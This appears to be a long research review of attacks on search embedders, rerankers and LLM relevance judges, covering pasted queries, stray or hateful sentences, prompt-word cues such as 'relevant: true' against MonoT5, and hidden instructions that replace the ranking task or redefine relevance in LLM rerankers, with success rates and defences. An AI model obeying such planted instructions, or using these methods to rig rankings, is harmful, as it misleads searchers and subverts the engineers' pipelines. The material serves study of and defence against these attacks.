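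For query and keyword injection, Tamber and Lin used two kinds of passage. Random passages were ordinary MS MARCO text on a different subject, while scrambled passages were the same length but made of randomly drawn words. For sentence injection, they took the passage that each model scored highest for the query and added sentences from elsewhere in MS MARCO. They varied the position (start, middle or end) and the number of insertions.

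The tests covered five embedders: BGE-base, BGE-large, Arctic-base and two versions of E5, only one of which had been trained on labelled search data. The four rerankers were MonoT5-base, MonoT5-large and RankT5-base, all built on T5, and a small cross-encoder called MiniLM (not the embedder of that name that GASLITE attacked). The tests also included GPT-4o and the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 as LLM judges. An LLM judge is an LLM prompted to grade how relevant a passage is, usually to save paying people to do it.

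The embedders ranked the planted passage against all of MS MARCO, and the rerankers ranked it against 100 passages that BM25 retrieved. The judges graded it from 0 to 3. Tamber and Lin counted how often the passage ranked first or received a 3. As a looser measure, they also counted how often it ranked in the top five or received at least a 2.

### Copying the query

This table shows the percentage of trials in which a planted passage with the query pasted at the start ranked first or earned a 3 from a judge.

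| Model | Random passage, 1 copy | Random passage, 3 copies | Scrambled words, 1 copy | Scrambled words, 3 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BGE-base | 0.4 | 17.5 | 2.3 | 43.5 |
| BGE-large | 0.0 | 12.0 | 3.5 | 38.6 |
| Arctic-base | 0.6 | 16.3 | 1.0 | 30.5 |
| E5, supervised | 0.0 | 20.4 | 0.4 | 22.7 |
| E5, unsupervised | 6.8 | 14.6 | 20.4 | 47.8 |
| MiniLM reranker | 13.0 | 24.7 | 8.9 | 20.2 |
| MonoT5-base | 7.6 | 29.3 | 10.5 | 32.8 |
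| MonoT5-large | 4.5 | 27.2 | 16.7 | 39.0 |
| RankT5-base | 1.9 | 15.7 | 4.5 | 23.3 |
| GPT-4o | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

With BGE-base, a string of random words that began with three copies of the query outranked every genuine passage in 43.5% of trials. That is a bad failure for a search model, but an attacker who wants to promote something has little use for nonsense, so the results for random passages matter more. Adding one copy of the query to a random passage had almost no effect on four of the five embedders. With three copies, the passage ranked first in 12–29% of trials, depending on the model. Larger models were not reliably safer. MonoT5-large did worse than MonoT5-base on scrambled words and only slightly better on random passages.

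Why should nonsense do better than real text? Tamber and Lin suggest that a passage without any coherent subject leaves more room for the query to dominate. A crude calculation shows how large this effect could be for an embedder. Suppose a passage's vector is just the sum of its words' vectors, all of length 1. The pasted query contributes $m$ words that all point towards the query, and the passage has $n$ other words. If those all point in a single unrelated direction, as they might in a text about one subject, the cosine similarity to the query is

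$$\frac{m}{\sqrt{m^2+n^2}}$$

If they instead point in random directions, they mostly cancel out. Their sum has a length of only about $\sqrt{n}$, and the similarity becomes roughly

$$\frac{m}{\sqrt{m^2+n}}$$

With a six-word query and 58 other words (about the average length in MS MARCO), one copy of the query gives 0.10 in the coherent passage and 0.62 in the scrambled one. Three copies give 0.30 and 0.92. Real embedders mix the words before combining them, so these numbers are only a crude illustration. The explanation is also incomplete, because the T5 rerankers show the same pattern without computing a separate vector for the passage.

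Keywords alone worked less well than the full query. With BGE-base and scrambled words, passages with three sets of keywords ranked first in 18.4% of trials, compared with 43.5% for passages with three copies of the query. The omitted words carry almost no weight in BM25, so the embedder must be responding to more than rare shared words.

For most models, adding the query at the start of a passage worked best. The clearest exception was the unsupervised E5, where a random passage with one copy of the query at the end ranked first in 22.1% of trials.

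Tamber and Lin inserted the exact wording of the query, which a real attacker would have to guess. When Ben-Tov and Sharif gave attackers only the subject of the queries, stuffing mostly failed. Still, some queries are easy to guess, and a shop's competitors will know many of them.

On unfamiliar material, one copy of the query was often enough to make a planted passage rank first. Most of these embedders and rerankers had trained on MS MARCO, so the table probably makes them look more resistant than they are. Tamber and Lin repeated the test with MonoT5-large on other collections, again pasting the query once into random passages. The planted passage ranked first in 98.9% of trials on claims about climate change, 85.2% on scientific claims and 74.6% on questions about finance. For BGE-large the figures were 18.1%, 18.1% and 2.8%. Tamber and Lin point out that the queries in the two worst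 collections are claims. A model may well treat a passage containing the claim word for word as the best possible match, but that does not explain the result on finance questions.

### Passages that were nearly good enough

A website owner who wants to move a decent page up a few places has an easier job than someone promoting an unrelated one. Tamber and Lin took passages in fifth place and pasted the query at the start. This moved them to first place in 54.6% of cases with BGE-large and 71.1% with MonoT5-large. GPT-4o, which had never given a random passage a 3 for containing the query at the start, raised 46.0% of passages from a 2 to a 3. (In about 6% of cases it lowered the grade instead.)

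GPT-4o's zeros in the table show that it can recognise a passage about something else, but query words may still affect it. Its predecessor, GPT-4, could not always recognise such passages. *LLMs can be Fooled into Labelling a Document as Relevant* (Alaofi, Thomas and colleagues, 2024) reports that GPT-4 with a very short prompt gave the top grade to about 26% of random-word passages that contained the query. Among passages that nobody had tampered with, those that GPT-4 wrongly called relevant contained 80% of the query's words on average, compared with 69% for those it rightly rejected. The paper adds that word matches sway human graders too.

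Adding the query to a passage can still inflate the relevance grades that newer LLM judges give. Vo, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-32B in *The Effect of Multi-Lingual and Keyword Adversarial Injection on LLM Relevance Judgment*, using passages that search systems might realistically return, many of them partly relevant. Adding the query in any of eight languages raised the share of overrated passages by 3 to 12 percentage points. With the query in English, the share rose from 22% to 27% for GPT-OSS and from 26% to 38% for Qwen3.

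### A stray sentence in a good answer

In sentence injection, an attacker adds unrelated text, such as an advertisement, to a passage that already ranks well. The added text does not need to raise the passage's score.

The original passage stays in the collection, so the altered copy must outscore it to rank first. The table shows the percentage of trials in which a passage with one unrelated sentence added ranked first, with the percentage for the top five in brackets.

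| Model | Sentence at the start | Sentence at the end |
|---|---|---|
| BGE-large | 8.7 (56.3) | 10.7 (76.3) |
| E5, supervised | 9.9 (66.4) | 23.1 (83.7) |
| MonoT5-base | 0.4 (57.3) | 16.7 (96.9) |
| MonoT5-large | 0.0 (42.1) | 1.4 (88.0) |
| RankT5-base | 7.2 (74.4) | 14.2 (97.3) |

The top-five figures are weaker evidence of a flaw than they seem, because a passage with a stray sentence still contains the answer, and a ranking model can reasonably put it just below the clean version. The model should not rank it above the clean version, though. Tamber and colleagues later tested for this error more directly, using passages that people had graded as perfectly relevant. Before any defensive training, adding an unrelated sentence raised the score in 31.2% of cases for their embedder and 21.1% for their reranker.

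The LLM judges' prompt defines a 2 as a passage whose answer may be "hidden amongst extraneous information", which fits these passages. GPT-4o gave at least a 2 in 97.9% of trials with the sentence at the start, and most of those grades were defensible. But it gave a 3, the grade for passages dedicated to the query, in 53.2% of trials, compared with 22.6% for the smaller Llama model.

Oddly, GPT-4o wrongly accepted passages more often when the stray sentence was at the start, where a reader would notice it at once, than when it was at the end, where the figure was 30.6%. Adding a second sentence at the start raised the figure for that position slightly, to 55.7%. Nobody has explained either result.

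Hateful sentences worked about as well as harmless ones. Tamber and Lin compared the two using sentences of similar length, and all five embedders put the passages with hateful sentences first slightly more often. GPT-4o was stricter, giving a 3 to 41.4% of the passages with hateful sentences and 63.1% of those with harmless ones. A high rank therefore gives no assurance about the rest of the passage. This is hardly a fault in the embedders and rerankers, since they are trained for relevance and a pipeline like the shop's has a separate classifier for abuse.

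An attacker who doesn't know which existing passage to copy, or doesn't want to copy one, can have a language model write one instead. Tamber and Lin asked GPT-4o to write a relevant passage for each query, then added a random sentence at the start. With 100-word passages, MiniLM ranked the result first in 41.0% of trials, up from 0.4% with copied passages, and GPT-4o gave it a 3 in 98.6%. The increase for MiniLM is partly an artefact, because a newly written passage doesn't have to outrank an unaltered copy of itself in the collection. The top-five rate, which depends less on that copy, rose only from 62.5% to 76.7%.

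### Why shared words count for so much

A query contains no instruction, so pasting it into a passage can only work as a cue. The unsupervised E5 model helps show why embedders respond to this cue, because its training was simple. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Text Embeddings by Weakly-Supervised Contrastive Pre-training*, started from BERT and used about 270 million pairs of texts from the web, such as a question and an upvoted answer, or a title and the passage below it. The model learned to match each text to its partner among a batch of 32,768 pairs. Nearly all the wrong partners in such a batch are about something else, so a model can do very well by matching subjects and vocabulary. The batches will rarely, if ever, include a passage that repeats the question but doesn't answer it.

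This model was trained without instruction tuning or passages that people had labelled as relevant. A single copy of the query worked far better on it than on any other embedder, reaching 20.4%, compared with at most 3.5% for scrambled words. A cue response therefore requires neither kind of training.

The supervised E5 was further trained on labelled questions and on passages that look relevant but are not. This seems to have helped against a single copy of the question, with the share of random passages ranking first falling from 6.8% to 0.0%. With three copies, the share was higher for the supervised model (20.4% against 14.6%). The misleading passages that real search systems retrieve probably don't repeat the question three times.

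*Collapse of Dense Retrievers* (Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues, 2025) tested whether eight retrieval models score word overlap above an actual answer, using pairs of documents written for 250 questions. One document contained the answer, with four unrelated sentences before it and four after. The other was short and named the subject of the question three times without answering it. The models scored the document with the answer higher in only 0.4–8.0% of pairs. The test deliberately combines several weaknesses, including a bias toward short texts and toward matches near the beginning. When only the presence of the answer varied, most models scored the passage containing it higher, though Contriever did not.

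Lu, Chen and Eickhoff (2025), in *Cross-Encoder Rediscovers a Semantic Variant of BM25*, examined the internals of the same MiniLM cross-encoder that Tamber and Lin attacked. They ran it on pairs of documents that differed by a small change, such as one extra query word, and copied the activity of individual components from one run into the other to see which changed the score. Some components add up the matches between query words and identical or similar words in the document, with each repetition adding less. Others store how rare each word is, and later components combine this with the match totals. A simple linear formula built from these parts had a median correlation of 0.84 with the model's scores, compared with 0.46 for BM25.

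Much of what this reranker computes is BM25 with synonyms, and keyword stuffing affects both similarly, with diminishing returns. In Tamber and Lin's results on random passages, the second copy of the query raised MiniLM's failure rate by 8.9 percentage points and the third by 2.8.

Overlap also explains why the same passage can fool different models. Many of the passages with pasted queries or keywords that ranked first with BGE-large also did so with MonoT5-large, whereas HotFlip's passages almost never transferred. (MonoT5 has a further weakness to words from its own prompt, which is a separate matter.)

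Sentence injection needs a slightly different explanation, since an unrelated sentence adds no useful cue. Extra material can still lower a passage's score. Lu and colleagues found that MiniLM's score falls as irrelevant sentences are added, and Fayyaz and colleagues found that embedders score an answer sentence higher on its own than when the rest of its document follows it. In Tamber and Lin's tests, a second stray sentence made the passage less likely to reach the top five with every embedder and reranker. This penalty seems to come from dilution. Ordinary training has no examples that teach models to score a good answer lower for containing an advertisement, so a strong passage can include one such sentence and stay near the top.

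### Detecting pasted text

Perplexity filters are poorly suited to detecting this attack because each inserted sentence is normal writing. Tamber and Lin instead trained two classifiers to recognise altered MS MARCO passages. The training examples for both included inserted queries and keywords, along with irrelevant sentences that were random for one classifier and hateful for the other.

The classifier trained on random sentences missed at most 2.2% of any type of doctored passage on MS MARCO. On a collection of coronavirus research, it missed 8.9% of passages with random sentences and 12.7% of passages with hateful sentences. The other classifier missed about a quarter of the passages with random sentences even on MS MARCO. It also flagged 12.6% of the genuine passages in the finance collection, perhaps because its posts contain coarse language.

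False alarms are a serious problem at this scale, even for a detector that catches nine out of ten doctored passages. The better classifier wrongly flagged 1.2% of genuine MS MARCO passages, about 106,000 of the 8.8 million. If an attacker planted a hundred passages and the classifier caught them all, the search engine would still delete about a thousand genuine passages for each planted one. The attacks in the test were also made the same way as those in the training data, but a real attacker could blend the added sentence into the text.

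Changing the judge's prompt helps somewhat. Tamber and Lin told GPT-4o not to give a 3 to passages with unrelated content. On one set of queries, 9.8% of passages with random sentences added then got a 3, down from 42.5%. But the instruction also raised the average error relative to human grades from 0.56 to 0.64.

Filters made for prompt injection tend to miss pasted queries. Vo and colleagues tried PromptArmor, which asks an LLM to find and remove injected text before the judge grades the passage. The LLM usually left query words in because it did not classify them as an attack. When told to look for the query, it removed nearly every exact copy but missed some reworded ones. Relevant passages naturally contain query words too, so a filter that removed every rewording would damage the pages people were searching for.

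## The word "relevant" as an attack on T5 and BERT rerankers

An attacker who pastes a query into a page has to guess what people will ask. *Analyzing Adversarial Attacks on Sequence-to-Sequence Relevance Models* (Parry, Fröbe and colleagues, 2024) looks for words that raise a page's rank for any query, starting with words from the reranker's prompt, such as "relevant" and "true". The attacker has to guess the prompt but doesn't need to know the weights or the query.

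The experiment also bears on whether scoring models can follow instructions, though none of the rerankers tested had any instruction tuning. If a page rises in the ranking because it opens with "relevant: true", it looks as if the page's author has told the model what to answer. Nobody seems to have published a closer test of models like these.

### How MonoT5 scores a passage

The main target was MonoT5, one of the rerankers that Tamber and Lin later fooled with pasted queries. Nogueira, Jiang and Lin (2020) built it from T5 in *Document Ranking with a Pretrained Sequence-to-Sequence Model*. Every input consists of "Query:" and the query, then "Document:" and the passage, then "Relevant:". The model was trained on MS MARCO to continue with "true" for relevant passages and "false" for the rest.

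When it ranks, MonoT5 doesn't write anything out. T5 computes a number, called a logit, for every token that could come next, and MonoT5 uses only two of them:

$$p=\frac{e^{z_{\text{true}}}}{e^{z_{\text{true}}}+e^{z_{\text{false}}}}=\sigma(z_{\text{true}}-z_{\text{false}})$$

A planted word therefore helps only if it raises the logit for "true" by more than the logit for "false". (Nogueira and colleagues also tried ranking by the logit for "true" alone, and the results were useless.)

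Parry and colleagues illustrate the attack with the query "How long do fleas live?" and a passage that hardly answers it: "Fleas live a long time. Buy flea remedies here." MonoT5 gives this passage a score of 0.11. Prepending "relevant: true" raises the score to 0.25, and prepending a repeated "true" raises it to 0.46. Working "true" and "relevant" into the two sentences gives 0.33.

The researchers expected something like this for two reasons. A language model tends to continue a text consistently, so if a passage already contains a statement that it is relevant, "true" might be the natural next word. Repeating a word in the text may also make the model more likely to produce it next.

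But MonoT5 may not rely much on the meaning of "true". Nogueira and colleagues trained versions of the model with other answer words and compared their MRR@10, which is the average of 1 divided by the rank of the first relevant passage, counting only the top ten. With all the training data, the model scored 0.355 with "true" and "false", 0.340 with the two swapped so that "false" meant relevant, 0.353 with "hot" and "cold", and 0.358 with "apple" and "orange". So with enough examples, T5 can use almost any two words as labels.

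The choice of words mattered more when training data were scarce. With 20,000 examples, swapping "true" and "false" lowered the score from 0.261 to 0.235, and using two meaningless word pieces lowered it to 0.151, which is worse than BM25. A reranker trained on few examples may rely more on the ordinary meaning of "true", so a planted "true" might work better on it, though nobody seems to have tested this.

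### Fifteen ways to plant a word

Parry and colleagues took their queries from the 2019 and 2020 Deep Learning tracks of TREC, a long-running evaluation of search systems. For each query, BM25 picked 1,000 passages from MS MARCO and each model put them in order. The researchers then altered one passage at a time and measured how far it moved. Averaged over all pairs $P$ of a query and a passage, the mean rank change is

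$$\mathrm{MRC}=\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{(q,d)\in P}\big(\mathrm{rank}(q,d)-\mathrm{rank}(q,d')\big)$$

where $d'$ is the altered passage. A positive number means that passages moved up. The success rate is the share of passages that moved up at all, so an edit that only shuffled passages at random would score close to 50%.

The researchers planted four kinds of text: the prompt words, alone or combined; controls such as "information: baz", which has as many tokens as "relevant: true"; synonyms like "pertinent"; and longer words like "irrelevant" that contain "relevant". They planted each text one to five times, at the start, at the end or at random positions, which makes 15 settings. The tables show the best setting for each text and model, so a clearly negative figure suggests that no setting worked.

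They tested four sizes of MonoT5, the largest with three billion parameters (3B). They also tested BM25, the retrievers TAS-B and ColBERT, and Electra, a BERT-type cross-encoder.

### "Relevant: false" beats "relevant: true"

These are the mean rank changes for MonoT5 on the 2019 queries:

| Planted text | Small | Base | Large | 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | +1.0 | −9.1 | −3.7 | +0.8 |
| false | +1.3 | −0.8 | +6.7 | +2.1 |
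| relevant: | +12.8 | +63.6 | +14.8 | −4.3 |
| relevant: true | +5.4 | +31.1 | +4.7 | −5.1 |
| relevant: false | +4.2 | +47.4 | +9.0 | −3.1 |
| relevant: bar | +2.5 | +32.0 | −5.7 | +15.1 |
| irrelevant | −1.4 | +30.5 | −3.8 | −7.1 |
| information: | +111.7 | +57.4 | −4.3 | +6.2 |
| information: baz | +11.4 | +31.0 | +8.6 | +62.1 |
| important | −1.7 | −5.2 | +0.8 | +42.3 |

With MonoT5-base, five copies of "relevant:" at the start moved a passage up 63.6 places on average, and 78% of passages rose. On the 2020 queries the gain was 51.2 places. These results alone would suggest that the model took the label as evidence that the passage was relevant.

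The other results in the column make that very hard to believe. "Relevant: false" raised passages by 47.4 places, while "relevant: true" raised them by only 31.1 and "irrelevant" by 30.5. The nonsense phrase "relevant: bar" raised them by 32.0, so adding "true" after "relevant:" did no more than adding a meaningless word. All of these figures are for five copies at the start, so they are comparable. Results for the 2020 queries were similar, with gains of 32.0 places for "relevant: false", 18.3 for "relevant: true" and 34.5 for "irrelevant".

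The flea passage is also unrepresentative. "True" by itself quadrupled that passage's score, but in MonoT5-base it pushed passages down by 9.1 places on average, and only 22% of them rose.

The split into a shared part $c$ and a reversing part $r$ works on ranks as well as scores. Counting "relevant: true" as the positive version and "relevant: false" as the negative one, MonoT5-base has

$$c=\frac{31.1+47.4}{2}\approx39,\qquad r=\frac{31.1-47.4}{2}\approx-8$$

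Here $r$ is negative, whereas it would be large and positive if the model followed the passage's claim about its own relevance. Most of the effect is common to both versions. For the 3B model, $c$ is about −4 and $r$ is −1. Parry and colleagues write that "relevant: false" did better than "relevant: true" in all cases, but in their own figures for MonoT5-small, "relevant: true" was slightly ahead in both years, by 1.2 and 0.3 places.

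The trouble that many models have with "not" explains less here, because MonoT5 learned to choose between the words "true" and "false". The model clearly responds to the difference between them, which changes the ranking by 16 places, but it responds in the wrong direction.

The effect of position is further evidence against the idea that the model copies a verdict from the passage. The MonoT5 models generally moved passages up when "relevant" was added at the start and down when it was added at the end. If the models were copying, the end should be the best place for the word, because it comes directly before the template's own "Relevant:".

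So this looks like a cue response. One gap remains. "Relevant: true" is a statement about a passage, and none of the planted texts was an order. A sentence telling the model to rank the page first might do something else, although a model that prefers "relevant: false" to "relevant: true" is an unlikely candidate for obeying it. (Flan-T5, a version of T5 that does have instruction tuning, has resisted written orders.)

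### The control words that worked too well

Five copies of a control word, "information:", at the start of passages had the largest effect in the table. In MonoT5-small, they moved passages up 111.7 places, and 87% of the passages rose. "Relevant:" moved passages up 12.8 places in the same model. The word "information" isn't in the template and doesn't imply that the passage answers the query.

One possible reason is the colon. "Information:" has the same form as the template's labels, so it may disturb how the model divides the input into query, document and answer. Consistent with this, the control words did little for models without a template, and Parry and colleagues also suspect that the prompt's structure is involved. But the colon can't fully explain the effect, because "information:" had a slight negative effect in MonoT5-large. Nobody has traced what happens inside the model.

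Small changes in spelling also mattered. In MonoT5-base, "relevancy" and "relevantly" raised passages by about 13 places, while "relevance" lowered them by 2.3. The likely cause is how T5 splits words into tokens. If "irrelevant" contains the token for "relevant" but "relevance" does not, only "irrelevant" can act as a cue. A filter that searches for the whole word "relevant" would miss some of the words that raise a passage's rank.

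With the 3B model, "information: baz" moved passages up 62.1 places and "important" moved them up 42.3. Both gains were larger on the 2020 queries. The rows for "relevant:" alone, "relevant: true" and "relevant: false" don't show this weakness, because the bigger model responded to different cues. An attacker can find those cues by downloading MonoT5 and trying a list of words.

The attack lost most of its strength when the cue words were hidden in fluent text. Parry and colleagues asked ChatGPT and Alpaca, a small open LLM, to paraphrase passages using words like "relevant" and "true", or to put a summary containing such words in front. With MonoT5-base, the passages gained between 0.6 and 3.0 places. They had no paraphrases without the added words for comparison, so even this small gain may come from better writing. The summaries also raised passages under BM25, by 2.4 to 3.9 places, presumably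 because they repeated useful words from the passage.

### Rerankers with no prompt to attack

Electra takes the query and the passage as input, with a separator token between them, and its last layer produces a score. It uses neither "Relevant:" in its input nor "true" in its output. The next table compares it with the other models on the 2019 queries.

| Planted text | MonoT5-base | Electra | TAS-B | ColBERT | BM25 |
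|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| relevant: | +63.6 | +6.9 | +4.7 | +5.3 | −22.0 |
| relevant: true | +31.1 | +4.7 | +6.8 | +9.9 | −41.1 |
| relevant: false | +47.4 | +3.2 | +9.6 | +6.8 | −41.1 |
| irrelevant | +30.5 | +11.5 | +5.9 | +2.6 | −22.0 |
| information: | +57.4 | −2.1 | −1.1 | −10.3 | −2.4 |
| pertinent | −4.7 | +30.1 | +15.4 | −1.0 | −22.0 |
| important | −5.2 | +25.6 | +4.7 | +1.7 | −22.0 |

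The prompt words that worked so well on MonoT5-base barely moved passages in Electra, and in that sense the attack transfers weakly. But "pertinent" raised passages in Electra by 30.1 places and "important" by 25.6, with success rates of 77% and 78%, although both words lowered passages in MonoT5-base. "Irrelevant" raised passages in Electra by 11.5 places, so there too a word can help the attacker even when it means the opposite of what the attacker wants.

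Since Electra has no template, its response to "pertinent" can't come from treating part of the document as part of the prompt. The model may have learned in training that such words are more common in good answers, but an earlier experiment with BERT is a reason to be careful with that explanation.

In *BERT Rankers are Brittle*, Wang, Lyu and Anand (2022) had full access to the weights and used a HotFlip-style search to find words that would raise or lower a document's rank. They trained one BERT reranker on MS MARCO and another on ClueWeb09, a collection of web pages, and reranked 100 candidates per query. On average, adding three well-chosen words to the start of an irrelevant MS MARCO passage lifted it from the bottom half of the ranking into the top three.

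On ClueWeb09, the search kept returning the same words for unrelated queries. "Acceptable" lowered documents' rankings regardless of the query, while "tornadoes" and "hurricane" raised them. Adding the five most common harmful words to highly ranked documents dropped them by 83 places on average. The researchers found that the recurring words were not frequent in the collection and had little statistical connection with the relevance labels. The words behave like cues, but simple patterns in the training data don't explain their effect. It could come from BERT's pretraining or be closer to the numerical weaknesses that HotFlip exploits in embedders.

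### Why ColBERT and BM25 hold up

ColBERT keeps a separate vector for every token of the query and of the passage. It finds the best match in the passage for each query token and adds up the results:

$$s(q,d)=\sum_{i}\max_{j}\ \mathbf{q}_i\cdot\mathbf{d}_j$$

In the flea query, the token "fleas" best matches "fleas" in the passage. A planted "relevant" isn't the best match for any query token, so it doesn't affect the maximum. If the token vectors were fixed, adding words could never lower the score. But ColBERT computes each token's vector from the surrounding text, so planted words can lower it, and adding "information:" moved passages down by 10.3 places. These effects are small compared with MonoT5's.

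With BM25, adding "relevant" only makes a passage longer, because search queries rarely contain that word. No passage rose in the ranking. "Information:" lowered passages by only 2.4 places because the software ignores that word as too common, so the altered passage tied with the original and was ranked below it. Word overlap explains why pasted queries work, but these results rule it out as the reason "relevant:" works on MonoT5.

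BM25's losses help in interpreting the other figures. In a passage of average length, about 58 words, one additional word lowers the BM25 score by roughly 0.7%, if $k_1=1.2$ and $b=0.75$. That drop moved passages down 22 places on average. Scores in a list of 1,000 candidates are so close together that tiny differences can move a passage a long way, so 63.6 places may not reflect a large change in MonoT5's score either.

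### Would a user notice?

Planted words shifted monoT5's rankings most for passages ranked around 500 to 700 and much less for those in the top 200. Nobody looks that far down the list, so moving a passage from 600th to 536th place doesn't help an attacker unless a later stage of the pipeline takes in that many passages.

Parry and colleagues also estimated the damage to the first ten results. In their worst case, every irrelevant passage contains whichever planted text helps it most, and the relevant passages are unchanged. MonoT5's nDCG@10 then fell from 0.70 to 0.67 on the 2019 queries and from 0.68 to 0.64 on the 2020 queries. Electra's fell by 0.02 and 0.03. These losses are modest for a scenario that favors the attacker, who in practice can't choose a different text for each query.

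In the same test, ColBERT fell from 0.66 to 0.62 on the 2020 queries, as much as MonoT5, although hardly any planted text moved its passages much on average. The worst case may measure sensitivity to edits in general. The 21 planted texts in 15 settings give up to 315 variants of every passage, and one of them will probably score higher than the original in any model whose scores change slightly with each edit.

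Choosing the best of 15 settings is less of a problem for the averages. The two years' figures for each text use the same setting and mostly agree, which would be unlikely if the large effects were due to chance. But the choice does make some comparisons unreliable, because the settings can differ between texts. For MonoT5-large, the figure for "relevant: true" comes from copies at the end and the one for "relevant: false" from copies at the start. The significance stars don't help much, since even a change of 0.3 places gets one.

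### Newer rerankers

MonoT5 dates from 2020, and even the 3B version is small by current standards. No one seems to have published a rerun of the true/false and relevant/irrelevant comparisons on a recent cross-encoder. Later studies have tested other kinds of planted text. *Exploiting Positional Bias for Query-Agnostic Generative Content in Search* (2024) reports that promotional text can be added to a document without lowering its rank, whatever the query, and that this is easier when an LLM writes the promotion to suit the document's subject. It attributes this to transformers' sensitivity to the position of words in a text.

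Tamber and colleagues attacked a reranker based on Qwen3-0.6B, a small recent LLM. When they inserted a question about caffeine into the middle of a text about the fall of the Roman Empire, the reranker ranked that text first for the question. Adding an advertisement for a health product to the start of a relevant passage raised the passage's score. Recent rerankers can still respond to misplaced words, but we can't tell from these examples whether "relevant: false" would help a page.

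MonoT5 is still used, including as a defence. *SilentRetrieval* (2026), which plants optimised passages in RAG systems, found that they reached the top ten in 84.6% of cases without reranking and in 68.4% with MonoT5-base as the reranker. The paper adapts attacks to only one reranker, a small MiniLM model. An attacker who expected MonoT5-base could also try putting "relevant:" at the start of each passage.

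## Written instructions against rerankers built on large language models

MonoT5 was not trained to follow instructions, and Parry and colleagues did not plant any in documents. LLM rerankers usually have had that training, so they should be the scoring models most likely to follow an instruction hidden in a document.

Qian, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *The Ranking Blind Spot*, designed two kinds of instruction to attack rerankers built on large language models and found that both often worked. Yin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Vulnerability of LLM Rankers to Prompt Injection Attacks*, repeated the experiment and extended it to more models, ranging from 600 million to 70 billion parameters.

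### Four ways to ask for a ranking

*A Comparative Reproducibility Study of Jev and Leading Reranking Models* (Ebrahimi, Mirrokni and colleagues, 2026) describes four ranking formats. In pointwise ranking, the model reads one document at a time and grades it. In pairwise ranking, it reads two and picks the more relevant one. The shop's ten documents make 45 pairs, and the number of pairs grows with the square of the list's length. In setwise ranking, the model picks the best document from a small set, and a sorting algorithm builds the full ranking from many such picks. In listwise ranking, the model reads a numbered list and writes out the whole order.

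In every format except pointwise, the attacker's page appears in the same prompt as competing pages. A typical pairwise prompt gives the query, asks which passage is more relevant, shows passages A and B, and then asks for the answer. An instruction at the end of passage B therefore comes after the engineer's question and right before the model responds.

The ranking format also affects how much an instruction gains. With full pairwise ranking, an irrelevant page has to win nine comparisons to top a list of ten. If the instruction works 90% of the time, independently in each comparison, the page wins all nine only 39% of the time ($0.9^9$). If it works 99% of the time, the page wins all nine 91% of the time. Real comparisons aren't independent, since the same instruction appears in all nine, but a 90% success rate per comparison still doesn't mean a 90% chance of first place.

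### Replacing the task or redefining relevance

Both of Qian and colleagues' attacks add an unusual string, the marker, to the attacker's passage, along with a few lines addressed to the model. One attack tells the model to stop judging relevance and instead name the passage that contains the marker. The other still asks it to judge relevance, but redefines relevance so that the marker counts for more than anything else in the passages.

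An attacker who replaces the task has to know what kind of answer the engineer asked for, such as a single letter. Redefining relevance doesn't require that knowledge, because the model still answers in the engineer's format. It may also be harder to detect. *Reasoning Hijacking* (2026) reports that planting false criteria misleads LLMs that classify spam and toxic text, and can bypass defences designed to detect a change of goal.

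Qian and colleagues used the 2019 and 2020 TREC queries, for which people had graded the passages. In each trial, they first ran the model on unaltered passages, then added the instruction to a passage it had not chosen and ran it again. The attack succeeded if the model chose that passage or, in listwise ranking, put it first. They ran up to 4,096 trials per condition, with two passages per prompt in pairwise ranking and four in the other formats.

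The success rate excludes trials in which the model gave an unusable answer, which can leave very few trials. For Gemma-3-27B, the original listwise success rate for an instruction that replaced the model's task was 94.9%, based on 256 answers. Yin and colleagues found an error in the listwise version of that instruction. With a corrected version, they got 3,815 usable answers and a success rate of 92.8%.

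### How often the orders worked

This table shows Yin and colleagues' success rates, in percent, on the 2019 queries with the order at the end of the passage.

| Model | Pairwise, task replaced | Pairwise, relevance redefined | Setwise, task replaced | Setwise, relevance redefined | Listwise, relevance redefined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 100 | 75 | 76 | 37 | 2 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 100 | 3 | 73 | 71 | 18 |
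| Qwen3-8B | 96 | 8 | 87 | 84 | 38 |
| Qwen3-14B | 90 | 98 | 89 | 97 | 97 |
| Qwen3-32B | 96 | 95 | 90 | 96 | 97 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 16 | 4 | 8 | 0 | 17 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 61 | 38 | 56 | 39 | 30 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 96 | 92 | 94 | 89 | 92 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 99 | 71 | 95 | 91 | 99 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 99 | 100 | 98 | 100 | 100 |
| Flan-T5-Large (0.8B) | 4 | 6 | 7 | 7 | no valid output |
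| Flan-T5-XL (3B) | 4 | 3 | 6 | 5 | no valid output |

For the eight models that both papers tested, the pairwise and setwise results differed by less than six percentage points on average. Results for some of the smaller models differed more. When the attack redefined relevance, its success rate against Qwen3-8B fell from 27% in the original paper to 8% in the second for pairwise ranking, and rose from 62% to 84% for setwise ranking. Yin and colleagues suspect that subtle differences in the computing setup caused these gaps. If so, a single figure for a small model isn't very reliable.

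Yin and colleagues also measured the damage to a whole ranking. BM25 retrieved candidates, an LLM reranked the top 100 setwise, and every passage that people had graded irrelevant contained the injected instruction. When the instruction replaced the reranker's task, Qwen3-14B's nDCG@10 fell from 0.746 to 0.140. BM25 alone scored 0.506, so the results would have been much better without the reranker. But no real attacker controls every irrelevant page and none of the relevant ones, as Yin and colleagues acknowledge. The success rates in the table are a better guide for an attacker with a single page, and that page must first be retrieved to reach the reranker.

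In this reranking test, instructions at the end of a passage did more damage than instructions at the start for 14 of 15 models, with an average difference of 0.11 in nDCG@10. Qian and colleagues had called the weakness independent of position, but one of their own results contradicts this. When instructions redefined relevance for Qwen3-32B, the pairwise attack success rate was 95% with the instructions at the end and 59% with them at the start.

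The attacks also seem to work better in shorter passages. Success rates were highest on a collection with about 50 words per document and lower on one with about 290. Yin and colleagues suggest that longer text dilutes the instruction.

### Is this obedience?

Neither paper tested a reversed instruction or a neutral text of the same length, so we can't calculate the shared part $c$ or the reversing part $r$. A reversed instruction could tell the model to choose the passage *without* the marker. A model that follows instructions would then reject the marked passage, while one that reacts to the marker or the commanding tone would still choose it.

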